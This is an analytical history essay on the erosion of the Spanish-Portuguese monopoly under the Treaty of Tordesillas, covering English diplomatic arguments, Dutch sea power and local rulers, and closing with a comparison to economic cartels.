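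Henry VIII's break with Rome in 1534 made this harder for the merchants, since the Inquisition could now arrest them as heretics. Hoffman, in *Diplomacy and the Papal Donation 1493-1585*, thinks the few trials reminded the other merchants that they were under suspicion, though even after 1558 arrests were much rarer than historians used to believe. After the break, English lawyers also no longer had to take the papal donation seriously. Yet English ships didn't challenge the monopoly for nearly twenty years, and by then Catholic France had been doing so for decades. The motive was probably commercial, since cloth sales at Antwerp collapsed in the early 1550s and London merchants began to look for customers elsewhere.

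In 1553 a group of English merchants sent ships to the Guinea coast for gold and pepper, and Portugal protested. By 1555 the merchants were arguing that the king of Portugal could close the places he held, but not coasts whose own rulers wanted to trade. But Mary I had married Philip of Spain the year before, and the royal council sided with Portugal and forbade the voyages.

Elizabeth, who succeeded Mary in 1558, was a Protestant and had no Spanish husband to please. In the early 1560s her secretary William Cecil, later Lord Burghley, offered Portugal the merchants' rule, under which the English would stay away from places that obeyed the Portuguese king. He also told the Spanish ambassador that the pope had no right to divide the world. In 1570 Pius V declared Elizabeth deposed, which gave her another reason to deny that popes had such a right.

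### Hawkins and the places Spain did hold

John Hawkins, a Plymouth shipowner, could not use the merchants' rule because every port where he sold slaves was unquestionably Spanish. In 1562 he took at least three hundred Africans from the Guinea coast, some by purchase and some by force, and sold them in Hispaniola, the oldest Spanish colony in America. He went again in 1564 with one of the queen's ships. He and Cecil relied instead on the old commercial treaties between England and Charles V, which let each ruler's subjects trade in the other's dominions and made no exception for the Indies.

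England therefore had two conflicting arguments. The rule about possession let Englishmen trade only where Spain was absent, while the treaties, as Cecil read them, also let them trade where Spain was present. Anyone who used both arguments was claiming the right to trade everywhere.

Neither persuaded Spain. Hoffman's notes list about twenty letters on the subject that the Spanish ambassador in London sent home between October 1565 and October 1567. In September 1568 a Spanish fleet caught Hawkins at San Juan de Ulúa, the port of Veracruz, agreed to a truce and then attacked him. Only two of his ships got home. Laughton, in *The Elizabethan Naval War with Spain*, credits Hawkins with breaking the Spanish monopoly at sea. That is generous, because the crown stopped the trade within six years even though the colonists were willing to buy from him. Afterwards the English went to the Caribbean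 mainly to rob.

### What Elizabeth told Mendoza

Francis Drake, who commanded the other ship that escaped from San Juan de Ulúa, sailed through the Strait of Magellan in 1578, plundered Spanish shipping off Chile and Peru, loaded cloves at Ternate and returned to Plymouth in September 1580. Bernardino de Mendoza, Philip's ambassador in London, demanded the treasure back. Elizabeth's answer is the best-known English statement against the monopoly. It comes from Camden's *Annales rerum Anglicarum, et Hibernicarum, regnante Elizabetha*, published in London in 1615.

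In Camden's account, the queen answered that the Spaniards had brought the trouble on themselves by shutting her subjects out of trade, against the law of nations. She would keep the treasure safe, although she had spent more than it was worth putting down rebels whom Spain had encouraged. She did not see why anyone should be barred from the Indies. The pope had no authority to bind princes who owed him no obedience, and could not give away what was not his. Spaniards had touched here and there on the coasts, put up a few huts and named some rivers and capes, but this did not make them owners. Without possession, even an old claim was invalid, so other princes could trade in those regions and settle wherever no Spaniards lived. She also held that the sea, like the air, was common to all.

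Mendoza's letters give a different account. British History Online's *Simancas*, an English summary of papers from the Spanish state archive, includes those he wrote in October 1580. On 16 October he reported that the queen would not receive him, which he thought was because she wanted to hide part of the plunder and wait for news of an alliance with France. She had spent more than six hours with Drake. Five councillors, including Burghley, had ordered the money to be put in the Tower of London, as the government had done when an English pirate robbed a ship from the Indies in Charles V's time. Leicester, Hatton and Walsingham, who had invested in the voyage, refused to sign, and the queen suspended the order. Meanwhile the court was spreading word that Drake had not brought much, and that he had earned it by trading with countries that owed Philip no allegiance.

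On 23 October Mendoza described the argument Leicester and Hatton were making in the council. They held that no treaty forbade Englishmen to go to the Indies, so they could go at their own risk, and if they came home safely nobody could demand their punishment. He called this "a fine excuse". The same day two secretaries brought him a message from Elizabeth, who said she had made careful inquiries and that Drake had done no harm to Philip's subjects or in his dominions. Mendoza showed the secretaries some of his evidence, including a claim for 385,000 dollars from a single ship. A week later, he wrote, the English were admitting to twenty tons of silver and five boxes of gold.

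Camden's account of Elizabeth and Mendoza's letters agree on Ireland, since in the letters her message also implied that Spain had backed the rebels there. They hardly agree on Drake. Camden has her defend the voyage, while in the letters she denies that there was anything to defend. Nobody in Mendoza's October letters attacks the papal donation or calls the sea common. Mendoza would have had good reason to report such an answer, because Philip would have needed to reply to it, and he did report the much weaker argument about treaties. She could not have given him that answer in person that autumn. In a letter of 9 January 1581, also on British History Online, he explained that he had no answer from her to send about the robberies because she had twice refused to see him and he had not asked again.

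She may have sent it in writing or said it later. More likely, Camden, who had access to Burghley's papers, combined into one speech arguments that English ministers had been making for years. Historians of his time often composed speeches this way. The passage about settling where no Spaniards lived was also useful in 1615, when Spain was objecting to the English colony in Virginia. But it would have suited 1580 too, two years after Elizabeth had licensed Humphrey Gilbert to found a colony on the same terms.

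The letters are better evidence of what held England back. In February 1580, while Drake was still at sea, Mendoza wrote in a dispatch published on British History Online that English merchants were furious with the two or three courtiers who sent out pirates, because Philip might seize the merchants' goods in return. He thought England had grown rich over the previous ten years mainly by carrying Spanish goods, and he wanted Philip to make English shippers ask for a licence each time so that they would be careful not to offend him. By the following January he was also advising that every foreign ship found in the Indies should be sunk with everyone on board. Leicester and Hatton had themselves taken a position not far from this, saying that Englishmen went there at their own risk.

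### Burghley's draft of 1587

England and Spain were at war from 1585. In 1587 Elizabeth's government prepared instructions on the Indies for peace talks planned at Bourbourg in Flanders, and a draft in Burghley's hand survives. Unlike the speech in Camden, the draft is certainly an official English statement. It is also milder, and its passage on the Indies does not mention the pope.

Burghley granted that Charles V and the king of Portugal had had good reason to keep others out, since the profits repaid the discoverers for their costs. Leo X had made the same argument in Portugal's favour in 1514, but Burghley used it to limit the monopoly. If the monopoly was a reward for discovery, it could not cover places that Spaniards and Portuguese had never discovered. He argued that applying the word "Indies", which had no fixed boundaries, to every unknown land in the east and west would leave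 those lands undiscovered and their people ignorant of Christ. He ended with a verse from the Psalms, that God had kept heaven for himself and given the earth to the sons of men.

England would make a substantial concession by observing whatever rules had applied under Charles V, and the equivalent rules for Portugal's possessions. In return, the commissioners were to ask for exceptions allowing the English to trade where the French already did so with the goodwill of the inhabitants, and in places that Englishmen discovered and where no Christians had lived or traded. The talks failed when the Armada sailed in 1588.

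Ten years later Elizabeth's councillors were divided over peace with Spain. The Earl of Essex, who wanted to fight on, complained that the peace party would not defend the Indies trade for fear of losing the treaty. At Boulogne in 1600, in another attempt at peace that failed, the English conceded less than he had feared, offering only to stay out of places where Spaniards had actually settled. The queen's charter to the East India Company, granted on 31 December that year, followed the same rule.

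### Article 9 of the treaty of 1604

James I, who came to the throne in 1603, regarded the war with Spain as a private quarrel of Elizabeth's. In May 1604 his commissioners, led in practice by Burghley's son Robert Cecil, began six weeks of talks in London with the Spanish and Flemish deputies. Their instructions on the Indies repeated those of 1600. They could promise that Englishmen would not go where Spaniards were "planted", but they were to refuse to give up access to the rest of the Indies, including the lands of "divers great kings" with whom the Spaniards themselves traded as foreigners. This was because it would be an indignity to accept by treaty an exclusion that the king of Spain could not enforce with his ships.

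The Spaniards rejected this and wanted the English out of the Indies altogether. They proposed that the treaty exclude them expressly or by clear implication, or that James declare in writing that his subjects went there at their own peril. Leicester and Hatton had claimed little more than that for Drake. In 1604 the English refused to put this in writing, saying that no treaty with France or any other prince had such a clause and that it would injure the king's honour. They added that free trade in only one direction was contrary to the law of nations. Alessandro Rovida, a senator of Milan who was negotiating for Spain, replied that a treaty could limit the ordinary rule, and that limits were not strange here because the Indies were a new world.

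In article 9, the two sides agreed to free commerce in all the kingdoms, dominions and islands of both kings "where commerce existed before the war", according to "the use and observance of the ancient alliances and treaties". The article does not name the Indies. The journal of the talks records that this left the question of trade there to each side's interpretation of the older treaties.

Cecil soon told the English ambassador in France that the article was "a pregnant affirmative for us". He reasoned that it covered all of Philip's dominions, including the Indies, which no old treaty had excluded. The antiquary Robert Cotton had listed six treaties for the talks, dating from 1489 to 1543. The strongest was the treaty of 1520, which allowed the subjects of Henry VIII and Charles V to trade in every land and port that either ruled. The Spaniards were just as sure that the article shut the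 English out.

Spain had the better case on the wording. If "commerce" meant lawful commerce, there had been none in the Indies before the war, because Spanish law forbade it. The phrase "use and observance" referred to how the parties had applied the old treaties, and Spain had never applied them in America. Philip II had also refused to confirm his father's treaties with England. The treaty of 1520 helped England less than Cecil admitted, because it gave merchants their freedom on the terms of a February 1496 agreement between Henry VII and the duke of Burgundy, who had no possessions in America.

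England gained more from the rest of the text. In article 2 the two kings promised to abstain from plunder and seizure in each other's dominions wherever they lay, by land or sea, and no line of amity limits the promise. The English had also been ready to make one concession, an express ban on Englishmen entering Spain's colonies. Spain refused the offer, which left Cecil free to claim access to all of them. Philip II had lost a promise from France in 1559 in much the same way, by asking for more.

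Cecil did not expect Spain to agree with him. He wrote to the English envoy at The Hague that princes left many things in great treaties to interpretation, to save the reputation of those who "will make no quarrel for things done" without their consent. Spain could therefore tell its subjects that it had conceded nothing, and England could keep sending ships.

### Virginia and the treaties of 1630 and 1670

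The first test of the English rule came in April 1606, when James granted two companies a charter to settle Virginia, in parts of America "not actually possessed by any Christian prince or people". Spain had a claim there. Its ships had explored the coast, and in 1570 Jesuits had founded a mission near the Chesapeake, which the Indians destroyed within months. Under the English rule, neither the exploration nor the mission counted as possession, because no Spaniard lived there when the colonists landed in 1607.

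The same rule ignored the Powhatan people, who lived there. Cecil's commissioners relied on the independence of native kings when they wanted to trade in the Indies, but the Virginia Company recognized only Christian owners when it wanted land. Vitoria's objection to Spain's title by discovery applied equally to England's claim to Jamestown.

The Spanish ambassador, Pedro de Zúñiga, pressed Philip III to destroy the colony, but Philip never sent the ships. Henry IV of France, whose subjects had used the argument from occupation for decades, envied the English. In March 1609 his minister Villeroy wrote that they were sending whole colonies to Virginia, and that the news had made the king more eager for such ventures.

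England and Spain fought again from 1625. Their peace treaty, signed at Madrid in November 1630, repeated the commercial article of 1604 almost word for word. But by then the English had settled Bermuda, New England, Barbados and St Kitts, none of which Spain recognised. A Spanish fleet had driven English and French settlers from St Kitts in 1629, but they came back once it left.

In 1654 Oliver Cromwell asked Spain for free trade with the Spanish Indies and freedom of religion for English merchants in Spain. The Spanish ambassador, Alonso de Cárdenas, reportedly answered that this was asking for his master's two eyes. Cromwell then sent an expedition to the Caribbean, which failed to take Hispaniola but captured Jamaica in 1655.

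The two crowns settled the question in another treaty of Madrid, in July 1670. Article 7 let the king of Great Britain keep for ever, in full sovereignty, all the lands in America that he and his subjects then held. Article 8 barred each king's subjects from the places the other held there, unless they had a licence. Spain had recognised Dutch possessions in America when it made peace with the Dutch in 1648, but first recognised English ones in this treaty. In return the English dropped Cecil's reading of the old treaties and gave up any right to trade in Spain's colonies, which was close to what they had offered in 1604.

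The treaty does not list the places or draw a boundary, so each side still had to prove what it held. English colonists had founded Charles Town, in Carolina, only three months before the signing. The king's charter for Carolina extended far enough south to include St Augustine, where Spaniards had lived since 1565. The summer the treaty was signed, a Spanish force set out from St Augustine to destroy Charles Town but turned back because of bad weather.

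## Why the Iberian monopoly gave way

The Iberian monopoly came apart in stages over two and a half centuries. The table counts the years to each stage from 1494.

| Stage | Event | Year | Years after 1494 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First foreign voyage into the zones | John Cabot reaches North America for England | 1497 | 3 |
| First lasting foreign trade | French merchants buy dyewood in Brazil | before 1515 | 20 or fewer |
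| First temporary concession | Spain makes a twelve-year truce with the Dutch | 1609 | 115 |
| First public recognition | Spain makes peace with the Dutch at Münster | 1648 | 154 |
| Formal abandonment | Spain and Portugal annul the line at Madrid | 1750 | 256 |

Some of these dates depend on definitions. If the second stage is marked by a foreign company rather than regular traffic, it dates from 1553, when London merchants formed a joint-stock company for the Guinea trade. The dates of 1609 and 1648 are firmer. They come from Spain's agreements with the Dutch Republic, the northern provinces of the Netherlands that had rebelled against Philip II. In the truce of 1609, Spain let the Dutch trade for twelve years in the parts of both Indies that it did not hold. Davenport finds the wording obscure, but the French and English ambassadors certified that Spaniards would also keep out of places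 the Dutch held. The 1648 treaty of Münster was the first public treaty in which Spain named the Indies and accepted that another nation's subjects could trade and hold territory there.

French ships had been trading in Brazil for more than ninety years before Spain made even a temporary concession. Spain and Portugal were still disputing their line a century after Spain had let the Dutch inside it. An explanation of the monopoly's failure has to cover both why rivals broke in so early and why Spain conceded so late, and most of the usual explanations cover only one.

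### Whether there was anything to lose

On a strict legal view, Spain and Portugal never had a right to exclude other powers, because the treaty of 1494 bound only the two crowns that signed it. Henry VII of England licensed Cabot to sail west less than two years later. Romero García-Aranda (2025) writes in *El tratado de Tordesillas* that the other European powers never recognised the division, and that it became waste paper to the Dutch, English and French once their fleets could rival those of Spain and Portugal. If so, the monopoly gave way only because the balance of naval power changed.

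This is sound as law but leaves out a good deal of the history, because outsiders behaved for long periods as if the exclusion mattered. Francis I forbade voyages to Portugal's discoveries for three years, and Mary I's council stopped the Guinea merchants. In the talks of 1607 to 1609 that led to the truce, according to Davenport, Spain and the Dutch argued about nothing more fiercely than Dutch trade with the Indies, which they would not have done over an empty claim. Apart from a few French ships around 1530, no Europeans but the Portuguese sent ships to Asia round the Cape of Good Hope until the 1590s. Distance and ignorance of the route partly explain this, but the effect on other European merchants was much the same as if the exclusion itself had kept them out.

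Erosion therefore means that the signatories gradually lost exclusive control of ports, cargoes and prices to outsiders, whatever the law was. The legal argument explains why outsiders felt free to go, but not why the French were in Brazil by 1515 while the Dutch reached Java only in 1596.

### Too much to guard

Portugal, with little more than a million people, claimed exclusive rights from Brazil to the Moluccas. A viceroy at Goa who wrote home in January, when the fleet sailed for Lisbon, could not expect an answer until September of the following year. In *Decay or defeat*, a study of Portugal's decline in Asia, van Veen (2000) argues that the king and his viceroy had too little force, spread over too much space, to control events there.

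The two crowns defended the places that produced silver, sugar or spices, and the routes home from them, and let the rest go, as one would expect of rulers with too much to guard. Spain drove the French out of Florida and Portugal drove them out of Rio, but neither kept foreign fishermen off Newfoundland for long, and Philip III left Jamestown alone.

But the zones were no larger in 1609 than in 1515. Their size helps explain how the French got in, though it cannot explain why Spain held out for another ninety years and then conceded. The signatories also lost places they had occupied. In 1605 the Portuguese garrison on Ambon, one of the clove islands, surrendered its fort to a Dutch fleet. In 1641 the Dutch took Malacca, one of the most heavily fortified towns in Asia, after a siege of several months.

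The Dutch had the same difficulty. Van Veen finds that neither the States General, the assembly that governed the Dutch Republic, nor the council at Batavia (now Jakarta), which ran the Dutch East India Company's affairs in Asia, had much more control over events there than the king of Portugal. But the Company, which the States General chartered in 1602, could choose where to attack, while the Portuguese had to defend every fort they owned, so distance hurt them a good deal more.

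### Rome's authority

Popes had backed the monopoly with a penalty as well as a title. When Nicholas V gave Portugal the Guinea trade in 1455, he forbade all other Catholics to trade there or enter those seas, under pain of excommunication or interdict (a ban on church services). This helped police the ocean at little cost, since the threat applied to a Catholic sailor wherever he went. But it did not deter Protestants, and from the 1560s most of the captains who raided the Indies were Protestants from France, England and the Netherlands. Many of them thought that robbing Spain served their religion. On this view, the Reformation removed the one sanction that cost the crowns nothing, so they had to rely on force.

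The order of events suggests that the Reformation did not start the monopoly's decline. French merchants were trading regularly in Brazil before Martin Luther published his theses against indulgences in 1517. Francis I was a Catholic when he challenged the division by asking to see Adam's will, and so was Henry VII when he licensed Cabot. The threat of excommunication had no visible effect on the Norman trade.

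Under Mary I, a Catholic, the English council stopped the voyages to Guinea. Mary's husband was Philip of Spain, and a note in *Diplomacy and the Papal Donation 1493-1585* points out that he was himself king of England when he made the truce of Vaucelles in 1556. The case therefore doesn't show whether the council was obeying the pope or obliging Philip.

The Reformation explains the later dates better. The Netherlands revolted in large part against Philip's persecution of Protestants, and without the revolt no Dutch Republic would have existed to sign the truce of 1609. Rome was also losing interest in the partition by then. In 1622 the papacy set up its own office for missions, the Propaganda Fide, and later in the century it sent bishops to Asia who answered to Rome instead of Lisbon. Portugal objected that the bishops were violating rights earlier popes had given it.

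### Money and ships

Four Dutch ships left for Asia in 1595, and only 87 of their 240 men came home two years later, according to *Sailing along the Wagenspoor*. By 1794 about 4,700 Dutch ships had sailed for Asia and about 3,300 had returned. Many of the other 1,400 stayed to trade between Asian ports. The Dutch East India Company lost only about 310 ships on the Cape route in all.

Counting each direction separately, Portuguese ships made about 1,930 voyages on the Cape route in the two centuries before 1700, while the Dutch East India Company's ships made about 8,080 between 1602 and 1794. Portuguese ships were also much less likely to arrive. Between 1600 and 1650 nearly one Portuguese voyage in five ended in a loss, against about one in thirty for the Dutch in the seventeenth century. Enemy attacks caused only about a fifth of the Portuguese losses in those fifty years. In the 1620s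 a group of experienced Portuguese officers blamed most of the trouble on ships that had become too big and were overloaded by merchants and crews.

These figures support the view that the outsiders simply outgrew Spain and Portugal, but van Veen's work complicates it in two ways. He writes that in its first forty years the Dutch company was far from the efficient business or war machine of later legend, and that many of its famous victories were defeats or wasted men and ships. He also argues that the Portuguese in Asia hardly suffered from the Dutch for most of the period from 1580 to 1645. That is too strong for some years, since Dutch captures of Portuguese ships in Asian waters peaked in the first decade of the seventeenth century and rose again between 1620 and 1625. But if he is even partly right, Portugal's trade was in trouble before the Dutch were strong enough to cause it.

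The other complication is that some of northern Europe's money came from Spain. In the early seventeenth century about 220 tons of American silver reached Spain every year. Van Veen estimates that 70 to 130 tons of this, and possibly as much as 180, went on to northern Europe, where Spain was paying and feeding an army in Flanders and buying arms. That is between nearly a third and about four fifths of the silver. Spanish troops had also taken Antwerp in 1585, and many of its merchants had moved north to Amsterdam with their capital. The outsiders would probably have grown richer anyway, through fishing and the grain trade with the Baltic. But Spain spent the profits of its monopoly on a war in the Netherlands, and some of that silver ended up with the people it was fighting.

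### The union of the crowns, 1580 to 1640

King Sebastian of Portugal died in battle in Morocco in 1578, leaving no children. His elderly great-uncle Henry, a cardinal, succeeded him and died in January 1580. Philip II of Spain, whose mother was a Portuguese princess, had a good claim and the only large army near the border, and his troops took Lisbon that summer. At Tomar in 1581 he promised the Portuguese Cortes that Portuguese officials would go on running Portugal and its empire. The partition remained in law, but one king now ruled on both sides of the line.

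This should have strengthened the monopoly, because the signatories could no longer quarrel and one king commanded both fleets. Sometimes it did. In 1606 Spaniards from Manila occupied Ternate and Tidore, which the Dutch had hoped to control, and in 1625 a joint Spanish and Portuguese fleet recovered Bahia, the capital of Brazil, a year after the Dutch captured it.

Along with this help, Portugal acquired Spain's enemies. Dutch merchants had been buying Asian spices in Lisbon and selling them in the north, so they had little reason to sail to Asia. After 1580 the States General declared Philip's Portuguese subjects enemies and let privateers take their ships. Philip in turn seized Dutch ships in Iberian ports in 1585 and 1595, and his son imposed a stricter embargo in 1598. Dutch merchants could no longer count on buying pepper in Lisbon, so they had good reason to look for it in Java.

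The Dutch reliance on merchants to fight overseas also worked against Portugal. *Wars Overseas* explains that the States General could not pay for large campaigns there and had to rely on merchants whose main interest was profit. The States General chartered the Dutch West India Company in 1621 to attack Spain's American possessions and treasure fleets. The Company captured a whole treasure fleet once, in 1628, but its conquests were mostly Portuguese. It took Pernambuco, the richest sugar region of Brazil, in 1630; Elmina on the Gold Coast in 1637; and Luanda in Angola in 1641. Portugal's coastal sugar and slave ports were easier to reach than the silver mines of Mexico, and taking them was more profitable than attacking a Spanish fortress.

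The union also drew money out of Portuguese trade. Many investors in the India voyages were New Christians, Portuguese merchants descended from Jews whom the crown had forced to convert. Van Veen argues that they came to prefer supplying silver to the Habsburg kings of Spain, who always needed it, and that this weakened the trade with Asia before the Dutch became a serious threat there.

In December 1640 Portuguese nobles threw off Spanish rule and made the Duke of Braganza king as John IV. He turned to the outsiders for help. In treaties that Davenport prints, France and the Dutch Republic agreed to join Portugal in attacking Spain's silver fleet. Portugal and the Dutch also agreed to send no ships, slaves or goods to the Spanish Indies, and to divide or share any conquests they made there, in the half of the world that Portugal had recognized as Spain's at Tordesillas.

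Spain's wars were probably not the main reason Portugal lost its empire, because the losses in Asia got worse after Portugal left the union. In the Atlantic they nearly stopped, and Portuguese settlers recovered Angola in 1648 and drove the Dutch from Brazil in 1654. In Asia, a truce held only from 1645 to 1652. The Dutch then took most of the remaining Portuguese towns in Ceylon and southern India, ending with Cochin in 1663. The union does seem to have done lasting damage, because it led to the creation of the Dutch company, which had no reason to dissolve when Portugal changed kings. But this explains the timing of Portugal's losses more than the result, since English merchants had already gone to Guinea in 1553, when Portugal had its own king and no quarrel with England.

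Spain found peace with the Dutch easier after 1640, because it no longer had to defend Portugal's colonies. In the treaty of Münster, it even agreed to treat places that the Portuguese had retaken from the Dutch since 1641 as Dutch, since Spain had already lost them.

### The rulers whom nobody consulted

All these explanations concern Europeans. Most people in the two zones had never heard of the line, and some of those who heard of it gave the same answer as Francis I. From 1513 Spanish commanders had to read the Indians a document explaining that the pope had given their land to the king of Castile. Martín Fernández de Enciso, a Spanish lawyer, wrote in a 1519 book that he had told this to the chiefs of the Sinú, in what is now Colombia. They replied that the pope must have been drunk to give away what was not his, and that the king who asked for it must have been mad. Enciso's interpreters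 were probably poor, and he may have improved the reply, but it was in print more than twenty years before Francis made his joke.

The French trade in Brazil depended on the Tupinambá, who cut the dyewood and carried it to the shore. In Chile, the Mapuche destroyed the Spanish towns south of the Biobío River in an uprising that began in 1598, and in 1641 Spain agreed at Quilín to treat the river as a frontier. Spain thus accepted Mapuche control over part of its zone seven years before it made the same concession to the Dutch.

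Portugal never had much of a monopoly in Asia except against other Europeans. The Ottomans, who had conquered Egypt in 1517, sent a fleet against the Portuguese fort at Diu, in western India, in 1538. The attack failed, but the old spice route through the Red Sea recovered. By the 1560s as much pepper may have reached the Mediterranean by that route as reached Lisbon around the Cape. In the same decade the sultan of Aceh, in Sumatra, got guns and gunners from the Ottomans, and he repeatedly attacked Portuguese-held Malacca. Even in Gujarat, where the Portuguese held several ports, they probably handled no more than 5 per cent of the trade.

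Asian and African rulers did much to help the English and Dutch break the Iberian monopoly. The people of Ternate expelled the Portuguese in 1575, after a Portuguese captain had murdered their sultan, so Drake could load cloves there four years later. In 1612 the ruler of Asebu, on the Gold Coast, let the Dutch build a fort because he wanted a rival to the Portuguese at Elmina. In 1622 an English fleet helped Shah Abbas of Persia take Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, from the Portuguese. In 1641 the sultan of Johor's men fought beside the Dutch at Malacca, and Garcia II of Kongo, a Catholic whose family had been Christian for a century and a half, joined the Calvinist Dutch against Portuguese Luanda.

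Some rulers shut the Portuguese out. The Tokugawa shoguns, who had united Japan, expelled them in 1639 for fear of their missionaries. Van Veen finds that five new or growing powers in Asia made things worse for the Portuguese: the Tokugawa, the Mughal emperors of India, the Nayaks of Ikkeri on India's west coast, Shah Abbas, and the Manchus who conquered China. In the sixteenth century the Portuguese had mostly dealt with small states that they could play off against each other, but by 1640 they faced several large ones.

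Few of the allies got what they wanted. In 1638 the king of Kandy, in the hills of Ceylon, made a treaty with the Dutch to drive out the Portuguese. By 1658 the Portuguese were gone, and the Dutch kept the coast for themselves. The Dutch also controlled the clove and nutmeg islands much more harshly than Portugal had. Davenport makes a similar point about the Europeans, who had demanded free trade and then claimed monopolies for their own merchants once they gained access.

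### What the dates can separate

The first intrusions, from 1497 to 1515, came before the Reformation, the union of the crowns and any foreign navy that could have beaten Spain or Portugal in the Indies, so none of these can explain them. That leaves two explanations, both already true when the treaty was signed. The zones were huge, and nobody outside Spain and Portugal had agreed to them. Because these conditions were present from the start, they can't explain the concessions, which must have followed from some change between 1515 and 1609.

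By 1609 the Dutch were Protestant, rich and strong at sea, and they were at war with a king who had inherited Portugal. Each of these could explain why Spain conceded to them. Because the changes overlapped, their order can't show how much each one mattered.

Comparing other peace talks helps somewhat to separate the causes, because one factor differs while others stay the same. In 1598 Catholic France made a good peace with Spain after winning on land, but it got nothing new in the Indies, and Davenport notes that it had little strength at sea. In 1630 Protestant England was too divided at home to press for much, and it got only a repeat of the 1604 article. Spain recognised England's colonies in 1670, after England had held Jamaica for fifteen years. So neither Protestantism nor success on land was enough. The outsiders who won recognition had ships and already held possessions overseas.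 Sea power is therefore the best explanation of the surrender, though the union of the crowns helped to decide when it came and who profited.

The comparison covers only a few cases, and it works better for Spain than for Portugal. In Asia the Portuguese faced the Dutch and the new local powers in the same decades, and often in the same battles, so comparing dates cannot separate the effects of the two.

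### What outlasted the partition

By 1750 outsiders held most of the smaller Caribbean islands, the Guianas and the Atlantic coast of North America from Georgia to Newfoundland. Spaniards had settled few of these places. They had settled the northern and western coasts of Hispaniola, but in 1605 and 1606 the island's governor forced those colonists to move inland because they were trading with foreigners. French hunters and planters moved into the empty land, and in 1697 Spain gave up the western third of the island, which is now Haiti.

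On the mainland Spain kept Mexico, Peru and nearly everything between California and Chile until its own colonists rebelled after 1810. Foreigners smuggled goods there on a large scale but had little legal trade. In 1713 Spain gave Britain the right to supply Spanish colonies with slaves for thirty years and to send one ship of goods a year. Romero García-Aranda regards this as the end of Spain's commercial monopoly, but it was at most a temporary end. A separate treaty with Britain cancelled both privileges in 1750, and Spain kept foreigners out of most colonial ports for decades afterwards. The colonies lasted because Spain had founded towns throughout them and sent priests and officials. The rule of occupation, which French and English ministers had used against Spain, therefore protected Mexico better than the pope's gift did.

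In 1681, 187 years after the Treaty of Tordesillas, Spain and Portugal were still arguing about where its line ran. A Portuguese expedition had founded Sacramento, opposite Buenos Aires, in 1680, and Spanish troops had captured it within months. Spain handed it back under a provisional treaty of 1681, and the two crowns appointed commissioners to determine which side of the line it was on, with the pope to decide if they disagreed. The commissioners did disagree, even after geographers joined them, and the Portuguese did not appear when the question went to Rome.

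Sampognaro, in *El Tratado de Madrid de 1750*, takes this persistence as proof that the line was a clear and valid frontier until Spain gave it up. He was a Uruguayan diplomat who sympathised with Spain, and he estimated that Spain lost more than six million square kilometres by the 1750 treaty, or about seven tenths of modern Brazil. The crowns' treaties from 1668 to 1737 did take the line for granted, as he says, but it was not clear, since nobody had ever located it, and the Portuguese were living on much of the land he thought Spain should have kept.

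Brazil's borders today are almost those of 1750, except in the south. Its people speak Portuguese, and most of them live in places that Portugal gained by occupation. But the treaty gave Portugal its start in Brazil. Measured from the Cape Verde Islands, the pope's line of 1493 would have been at about 31½° W and missed South America, whose easternmost point is at 34.8° W. The coast where Cabral landed in 1500 was on Portugal's side only because John II's envoys had got the line moved west.

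## When two leaders can keep others out

Spain and Portugal agreed not to compete with each other and tried to stop everyone else from competing with them. Companies do much the same when they form a cartel, an agreement among sellers to fix prices or divide a market. Economists have studied hundreds of cartels, many with known start and end dates, which together provide far more evidence of how such arrangements fail than one treaty can.

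### Why a shared monopoly attracts entrants

A cartel's members sell less than they would if they competed, which pushes the price above the cost of production. The gap is their profit, and the wider it is, the more a newcomer can earn by selling slightly below their price. The newcomer benefits from the high price without having to limit its own sales. A merchant who brought pepper straight from Java to Amsterdam in 1600 could charge close to the Lisbon price without having paid for any of Portugal's forts.

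Each member is also tempted to take the others' customers by secretly cutting its price. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow 2006) gives the standard condition for resisting this temptation. Suppose n equal firms share a monopoly profit of Π a year, and each values a dollar next year at δ dollars now, where δ is a fraction, higher for more patient firms. A firm that keeps to the agreement earns Π/n every year, which is worth Π/(n(1 − δ)) today. A firm that undercuts the others takes all of Π for one year, after which the agreement collapses and nobody earns a monopoly profit. Keeping to the agreement pays if δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, so δ has to be at least 0.5 for two firms and at least 0.9 for ten.

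By this test two is the best number of members, which may help explain why Spain and Portugal mostly left each other's main possessions alone. But the formula doesn't account for outsiders. Levenstein and Suslow consider entry one of the biggest problems that cartels face, and they point out that most theoretical models leave it out. If there are ten powers, a partition between two of them is easier to keep than one among all ten, but it leaves eight outside.

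### How long cartels last and why they end

In the collections of cartels that Levenstein and Suslow compared, the average duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. Many cartels broke up within a year, but 12 to 37 per cent lasted ten years or more. In nineteen industries that scholars studied individually, the mean was fourteen years but the median only six, because a few very long cartels raised the mean. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before its first breakdown.

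These figures depend a good deal on how researchers measure a cartel's duration. Some cartels continued on paper after they had stopped affecting prices. The Second World War interrupted others that might have gone on for years. In Suslow's own set of 71 cartels from the 1920s and 1930s, cartels lasted 8.3 years on average, but the 28 that the war did not cut short averaged 3.7 years.

In the nineteen industries, entry caused just over a third of the breakdowns. About a quarter came from bargaining problems, when members could not agree on new shares or prices after conditions changed. War ended 15 per cent and legal action a little over 10 per cent. Secret cheating ended fewer than one in ten, although many economists had regarded it as the main danger since George Stigler's 1964 article.

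Four larger collections of international cartels give a different ranking of the causes of collapse. Entry and substitute products ended between 16 and 41 per cent of the cartels, and cheating and disagreement ended between 24 and 59 per cent. The difference is partly because quarrels over shares are grouped with cheating in these collections. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that entry and bargaining problems are the most frequent causes.

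Cartel members often get better at bargaining with experience. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success, formed a better organised cartel in 1894, and in 1906 formed another that lasted fifty years. But the longer a cartel lasts, the more time outsiders have to respond to its high prices. Andrew Dick found that an American export cartel in its tenth year was 28 to 48 per cent more likely to dissolve than one in its fifth. Spain and Portugal had settled their quarrel over the Moluccas by 1529, but they met more outsiders in the Indies as the century went on.

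The most successful cartels worked to make entry harder. Fiona Scott Morton examined 47 attempts to enter routes that British shipping cartels controlled. The cartels let some newcomers in and started price wars against others. A price war typically lasted three months and cut prices by half in the ports the newcomer served. These wars worked best against small, poorly financed firms. Other cartels persuaded governments to help, with export tariffs for potash and anti-dumping duties for citric acid. American salt producers tried many legal and illegal methods in the nineteenth century, but each of their agreements collapsed within a year or two because starting a new saltworks was too easy. The diamond cartel often admitted new producers and continued to operate.

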